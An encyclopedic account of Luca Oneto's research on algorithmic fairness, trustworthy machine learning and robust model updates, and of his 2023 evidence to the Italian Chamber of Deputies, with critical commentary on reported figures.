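| Grades of US law students | 0.046 / 0.11 | 0.050 / 0.04 | 0.064 / 0.02 |
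| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055 / 0.55 | 0.065 / 0.07 | 0.070 / 0.03 |
| Grades in two Portuguese schools | 3.59 / 0.45 | 3.87 / 0.07 | 4.18 / 0.02 |
| First-semester university grades | 1.31 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.02 | 1.49 / 0.01 |

The percentile method had the smallest gap every time. The paper stresses that its error was on average only about 12% higher than that of Agarwal's method, but compared with the ordinary forest, the error rose by a substantial 14% to 65%. Some of that increase may not be a real loss of accuracy, because the error is measured against recorded outcomes that may themselves reflect discrimination.

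### Representations for new tasks

A model that is fair on one task can become unfair when someone adapts it to another. Oneto and colleagues tried to prevent this by using several tasks at once to learn a fair representation, a set of new features computed from the original ones. They required the new features to have the same average in both groups on every training task. Any linear model built on these features then has the same average prediction for both groups on those tasks, and a bound limits how far the averages can differ on new tasks of the same kind.

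One experiment predicted exam results in a London school that was absent from the training data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The constraint raised the error from 13.77 to 14.84 and cut the gap from 0.088 to 0.022. In the published averages for the school data, the constraint adds exactly 1.07 to the error and removes exactly 0.066 from the gap in all eight settings. Averages over 30 random repetitions would rarely differ so uniformly, and the discussion of the results does not mention this uniformity, so the figures need independent checking.

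### The causal account of unfairness

All these methods compare a model's outputs across groups. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, argue that this is not enough, because the right comparison depends on how the unfairness got into the data. Silvia Chiappa, a researcher at DeepMind, had developed this view in earlier work.

They describe the data with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their example of college admissions, gender can affect admission in three ways: directly, if the college treats equally qualified applicants differently; through qualifications; and through the choice of department. The direct path is unfair. The path through departments may be unfair too, if social pressure keeps women from applying to some of them. Deciding whether it is unfair takes ethical and sociological judgment, not just data.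 Once someone has decided which paths are unfair, they can use the diagram to estimate the effect of those paths and remove it from predictions.

Oneto and Chiappa apply this to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white ones. The company replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Oneto and Chiappa consider both criteria inappropriate. If police patrol non-white neighborhoods more heavily, the records of reoffending partly reflect policing. A perfect predictor of those records would meet both criteria and still reproduce the effect of the patrols.

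This argument also counts against FERM, because equal opportunity is a condition on error rates. The COMPAS result in the 2018 paper shows that FERM can correctly identify recorded cases at equal rates across groups, but it cannot show that the predictions are fair if the records themselves are unfair.

The causal approach has a weakness, since the true diagram is seldom known and a wrong one gives wrong estimates. Oneto and Chiappa accept this but argue that even a rough diagram helps people avoid unsuitable criteria. Their argument is persuasive for choosing a criterion but less so for correcting individual decisions, which requires much more detailed causal knowledge.

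### Unfairness within a group

A constraint on group averages does not ensure that a model treats members of the same group fairly. *Within-group fairness* (2023) studies this problem, which can arise in the loan example. Suppose higher values of both features indicate a better applicant, and two applicants from the same group have the values (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.5), so the first is better on both. The new feature, x₂ − 0.5x₁, is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so a model that gives it a positive weight ranks the worse applicant higher.

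Fair regression avoids such reversals because it preserves the order of people within each group. The difficulty arises instead between groups, where two people with the same original prediction can receive different final ones. This corrects the original difference between the groups if it came from discrimination, but is hard to justify if the difference came from something relevant to the decision. The causal account at least identifies what one would need to know to distinguish these cases.

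Equal rates can also come from treating one group worse. If a classifier recognizes 80% of good applicants in one group and 60% in the other, lowering the 80% to 60% satisfies equal opportunity without helping anyone. *What is Fair?* (2019) therefore examines Pareto efficiency, under which no group can do better without another doing worse. FERM's constraint does not forbid needless harm, although FERM discourages it by also minimizing the overall error.

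Dividing people into finer groups, for example by sex and ethnicity together, would reveal some unfairness that broad groups hide. FERM can handle several groups by adding one orthogonality condition for each group after the first. However, smaller groups contain fewer positive cases, so the guarantee weakens as the groups become finer.

### Biased labels and missing attributes

Equal opportunity uses the labels to determine who deserved a positive outcome. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups deserved a loan, but past loan officers marked all 100 in the first group and only 50 in the second as good applicants. FERM compares the model's approval rates among the 100 and the 50, and treats the other 50 as people who didn't deserve a loan.

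Demographic parity avoids part of this problem because its condition does not use the true outcomes. But the model still learns from the biased labels, and the condition removes every difference between the groups' predictions, including any legitimate ones. Neither criterion can correct the records without outside knowledge of how they are biased.

The law often forbids using the sensitive attribute, but leaving it out does not make a model fair. Oneto and Chiappa give the example of a music course with an entry test that favors men. In a simple version, the entry score is X = M + S, where M is aptitude and S is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the final score is M. The best linear prediction from the entry score alone is X/2, which gives a woman one point less than a man of equal aptitude. A model that also uses S can predict X − S, which is exactly M.

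The 2018 experiments also show the limits of leaving out the sensitive attribute. On the Drug data, removing ethnicity from the ordinary classifier reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.22. FERM reached 0.10 without using ethnicity for predictions, but it required ethnicity data during training to apply the constraint. Some legal rules allow this. The percentile method is less flexible because it requires each person's group at prediction time.

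In 2019, Oneto, Donini, Pontil and Amon Elders proposed another way around the ban. Their method predicts each person's sensitive attribute from the other features, then applies a model suited to the predicted group. According to the survey, accurate predictions allow useful group-specific models, while inaccurate ones act as a form of randomization that improves fairness. The method requires training data that records people's true groups, and a law that bans the use of ethnicity might also ban predicting it. If nobody has recorded the attribute, these methods cannot impose their constraints, and an auditor cannot measure the gap directly.

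## Trustworthy AI and public statements, 2020 to 2026

Oneto remained an associate professor in Genoa until 2024 and is now a full professor, according to Trieste Next's speaker page. He directs SmartLab with Anguita and Fabio Roli. When Roli joined the university in 2021, SmartLab began cooperating with PRA Lab at the University of Cagliari, and the two laboratories founded sAIfer Lab in 2024. On June 15, 2026, after about ten years as an associate editor, Oneto became Associate Editor-in-Chief of the AI journal *Neurocomputing*, according to the University of Genoa.

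In December 2022 the University of Genoa (2022) announced that Oneto, Roli and Anguita were coordinating its team in a European project on reliable and safe AI. The university did not name the project, but it was almost certainly ELSA, which funded much of the work described below. ELSA's page in the EU's research database, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, lists several of Oneto's papers. The list shows that the group also studies attacks on machine learning systems.

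### Several guarantees at once

Most research on trustworthy AI deals with one or two requirements at a time, but meeting one can make another harder to meet. For example, a detailed explanation of a decision may reveal private data. In *Towards Randomized Algorithms and Models that We Can Trust* (2023), Oneto, Ridella and Anguita ask whether a model can be trained for many requirements at once, with a guarantee that the results will hold on new data. They describe a model f by five measures, all of which should be low.

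| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Average error |
| N | Error on cases that the previous version of the model handled well |
| E | How badly a simple, explainable model imitates f near each input |
| F | Difference in error between groups, as in FERM |
| R | Error after the most damaging small change to each input |

The training procedure combines them into one cost, computed on the training data:

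Ĉ(f) = λ_A·Â + λ_N·N̂ + λ_E·Ê + λ_F·F̂ + λ_R·R̂

The weights λ express how much each measure matters to the user. Energy use is not in the formula because it is handled by restricting the class of models from the start.

The formula also leaves out privacy, because privacy depends on how the training procedure treats people's data. The paper uses differential privacy, under which including one person's record can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probability rises by at most about 10.5%, so the result reveals little about whether the person was in the data.

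To achieve this, the procedure picks a model at random, with probability proportional to e^(−γĈ(f)). If γ is 30, a model whose loss Ĉ(f) is 0.1 above the lowest is about a twentieth as likely to be picked as the best one. A larger γ makes better models more likely to be picked, but also gives each person's record more influence on the choice.

The main theorem therefore limits γ. If it grows no faster than √n, where n is the number of examples, then with high probability each measure on new data differs from its training value by at most a multiple of 1/√n. The privacy parameter ε is proportional to γ/n, so privacy also improves as the data grow. (The paper says at one point that a larger ε gives more privacy, but its own definition implies the reverse.)

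Another theorem covers models that draw a new rule for every prediction. It offers no privacy guarantee and, as printed, needs γ to grow more slowly than √n, because one term of the bound is proportional to γ/√n and would otherwise never shrink. The paper leaves out this condition, and it omits the proofs for lack of space. Such models would also be hard to defend in public, because the same loan application could be approved one day and rejected the next.

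These theorems guard against a model doing much worse on new data than on the training data, but they do not show that a good model exists. If no model in the class is both accurate and fair, they only ensure that this will be visible in the training data. The draw may also produce a mediocre model, because mediocre models can greatly outnumber good ones. Somebody still has to choose the weights, which determine how much accuracy to give up for fairness or robustness. The three authors returned to the subject in a 2024 journal article, *Towards algorithms and models that we can trust*, which CORDIS lists among ELSA's results.

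### Updates that lose old protections

In software, a regression occurs when an update breaks something that used to work. Similarly, a new version of a machine learning model can make fewer mistakes overall but fail on cases the old one got right. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, including Oneto, Anguita and Roli, showed that updates can also cause regressions in adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep its answer when an input is slightly altered to mislead it. The journal version came out in 2025.

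They tested seven published image classifiers that other researchers had designed to resist such alterations. The test used 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes, and each color value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images lost their protection. In one such update, the error rate on altered images fell from 40.65% to 36.70%, because 8.9% of the images became safe while 4.95% became vulnerable.

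Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the new model and trains it further. For each image with correct label y, it looks for the altered version x′ that makes the following total as large as possible, and then adjusts the model f to reduce it:

(1 − α − β)·L(f(x′), y) + α·D(f(x′), s(x′)) + β·[o(x′) = y]·D(f(x′), o(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss L. The second keeps f close to s, the new model before this extra training. D is the squared distance between two models' scores. The third term pulls f toward the old model o, but only where o is right, because the square bracket equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The weights α and β set the balance among the three terms.

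Angioni and colleagues compared RCAT with simply installing the new model and with two other methods. Positive-congruent training (PCT), from earlier work by Yan and colleagues, trains the new model to imitate the old one on unaltered images. PCAT is a version of PCT that trains on altered images. The table gives averages, in percent, over ten updates. The researchers chose updates that improved accuracy and robustness but left at least 3% of images newly vulnerable.

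| Method | Error, unaltered images | New mistakes, unaltered images | Error, altered images | Newly vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replacement | 12.1 | 2.9 | 39.2 | 4.9 |
| PCT | 7.4 | 1.3 | 54.3 | 16.0 |
| PCAT | 9.5 | 1.7 | 43.6 | 7.1 |
| RCAT | 10.4 | 1.9 | 39.5 | 4.7 |

PCT makes the model more accurate but destroys much of its robustness, and RCAT avoids this. Compared with simple replacement, however, RCAT reduced the share of newly vulnerable images by only 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000, and in three of the ten updates it increased the share. Its clearer benefit is on unaltered images, where new mistakes fell by about a third. According to the paper, RCAT mitigates the loss of robustness but does not prevent it, and on these figures the mitigation is slight.

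The paper's theorem closely follows the one for FERM. The limit on the difference between groups becomes a limit on the error among examples that the old model got right, and the guarantee still tightens at the usual rate of 1/√n. The theorem assumes that the old model is independent of the new training data, though according to the paper, other techniques could remove this assumption. It is doubtful that the assumption holds in the experiments, because the old models were presumably trained on CIFAR-10's training images too.

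### When the new errors fall on one group

Irene Buselli, who had worked with Oneto on the railway models, combined these questions with fairness in a doctoral thesis he supervised. In *No Metric Is an Island*, Buselli (2025) first considers unfair regression, her term for when an update's new mistakes fall mainly on one group. She measures it as the difference between two groups in the share of previously correct decisions that the update gets wrong.

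In the German credit data, new training examples raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 69% to 74%. But among people who deserved credit, the rates of new errors for foreigners and non-foreigners differed by 45 percentage points. Buselli combined two remedies. One chooses the settings with the smallest gap, provided that the error stays within 10% of the lowest available. The other changes the training to limit new errors in one of the groups. Together they reduced the gap to 22 points, but accuracy fell to 70%, which erased nearly all of the gain.

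The remedies also reduced accuracy sharply on COMPAS, the reoffending data. The update had raised accuracy from 57% to 74%, but with both remedies it reached only 64%, while the gap fell from 13 points to 5. The error rose from 26% to 36%, far more than a 10% tolerance should allow, and the thesis does not explain the discrepancy.

The other half of the thesis extends FERM to address robustness bias, in which some groups are more exposed to adversarial inputs than others. Suppose a classifier approves everyone with a score above zero, and all the good applicants score 1.0 in one group and 0.2 in another. All of them are approved, so equal opportunity holds. But if altering an input can lower a score by 0.3, every good applicant in the second group could be rejected, while those in the first would still be approved.

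Buselli's method, robust fair empirical risk minimization (RFERM), replaces each error with the worst error that any alteration up to a given size ρ can cause:

minimize L̃(f) subject to |L̃₁(f) − L̃₂(f)| ≤ ε̂

Here L̃ is the average worst-case error on the training data, and L̃₁ and L̃₂ are its values in the two groups. Buselli proves a theorem similar to FERM's, with guarantees for both robustness and the difference between groups.

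The linear loss that made the original FERM's constraint manageable doesn't work for this problem. It compares the groups' average scores, but for a linear classifier with weights w, the most damaging alteration shifts everyone's score by the same amount, ρ‖w‖. The shift cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the constraint doesn't account for robustness. In the example above, the averages differ by 0.8 with or without the alteration.

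Buselli therefore uses one curve that never falls below the true error count and another that never rises above it. Subtracting the lower estimate for one group from the upper estimate for the other gives a ceiling on the true difference. The ceiling may be well above that difference, so the method may reject some fair models. For linear classifiers the problem reduces to a series of standard problems, but for kernels and neural networks the program must search for the worst alteration and may not find it. The thesis leaves tests of RFERM on real data to future work, so how much the method reduces accuracy is still unknown.

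### Advice to biomedical researchers

Oneto has also written about these limits for people who use machine learning without specializing in it. In *Eight quick tips for biologically and medically informed machine learning*, Oneto and Chicco (2025) advise on adding medical knowledge to models. In *Nine quick tips for trustworthy machine learning in the biomedical sciences*, published in October of the same year, Oneto and Chicco (2025) call the current generation of AI systems "highly untrustworthy" and advise researchers to define what trust means for each application, consult everyone affected and put patients first.

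Their third tip concerns the limits of measuring trustworthiness. They consider the idea of a model discovering trustworthy behavior for itself largely aspirational, because nobody knows how to express trustworthiness in full as a mathematical formula. The practical alternative is a set of human-defined measures, like those in the 2023 theory. Most of these describe average behavior, so a model can score well and still be unsafe for a particular patient or for people with a rare condition. Some measures also conflict, and improving one can expose a weakness elsewhere. Oneto and Chicco therefore want evaluation to continue for as long as a model is in use.

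They are also cautious about explanations. Many methods explain a complex model's decision after the fact by approximating the model, and the approximation may not match what the model did. Researchers should treat such explanations as hypotheses to test. This caution also applies to the measure E above, because a simple model can reproduce a complex one's answers near a given input without working in the same way.

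### Evidence to the Chamber of Deputies

On September 19, 2023, Oneto gave evidence to the committee on productive activities, commerce and tourism of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of the Italian parliament. It was the first day of hearings in an inquiry into what AI could mean for Italian industry. He described AI as a shortcut (*scorciatoia*) in his slides, titled *Intelligenza Artificiale*.

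The slides contrast understanding a problem with replicating its solutions. They link replication to Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Understanding is linked to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. Understanding is hard and requires knowledge of causes, whereas replication needs only data and is enough for many problems. Cheap data, computing power and memory, along with heavy investment, made replication work. Oneto's examples of replication were predicting the next move in a game from millions of past moves, and the next word from an enormous number of sentences.

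The shortcut has a drawback, because data reflect people's ignorance of a phenomenon, their inability to measure important parts of it, and historical prejudice. Oneto concluded that people must align AI with humans by adding requirements such as robustness, explainability, non-discrimination and privacy. He proposed four means of control, ordered from least to most effective.

| Means of control | Difficulty of use | Difficulty of verification |
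|---|---|---|
| Checklists | Easy | Easy, and possible automatically |
| Technical reports | Easy | Hard on a large scale |
| Sample checks | Hard, as it is unclear what a company must produce | Hard on a large scale |
| Automatic tools | Hard, as it is unclear how a company submits its product | Hard |

All except checklists require experts and agreed, objective measures. Some measures from Oneto's own research could serve as these, but his research also shows why agreement is difficult, since choosing the weights means judging what matters.

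In the slides, Oneto calls accountability the main problem. He left open how much responsibility stays with the designers, and how much with the supervising authority, once a company has met its obligations. The question is most pressing for checklists, because a company can tick every box and still release a harmful model.

The committee approved its final report, the Camera dei deputati's *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024), on April 24, 2024. The report opens by defining AI through "replication or imitation" and attributes its progress to the availability of data, computing power, memory, money and skilled people. This passage closely resembles Oneto's slides, which suggests that he influenced the wording. It does not credit him, but the report lists him among the 82 people and organizations heard. The image of the shortcut was already in circulation, since Nello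 Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, had published a book called *La scorciatoia* ("The Shortcut") early in 2023 (Schiaffonati, 2023, an interview with him also titled *La scorciatoia*).

Three years later, on September 26, 2026, Oneto spoke at the Trieste Next festival on a panel about human and artificial intelligence. Trieste Next described its subject as how brains and machines are together changing learning and research.

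AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which challenges Oneto's contrast between replication and understanding. A system cannot copy the solution to an open problem from its data, because the data doesn't contain one. The best defence of the contrast is that it concerns how a system works, so even a new proof could come from recombining known techniques without understanding them. That may be right, but the contrast then no longer helps predict which problems AI can solve. Oneto's warning about data is less affected, because a loan decision learned from prejudiced records cannot be checked independently of its data the way a proof can.
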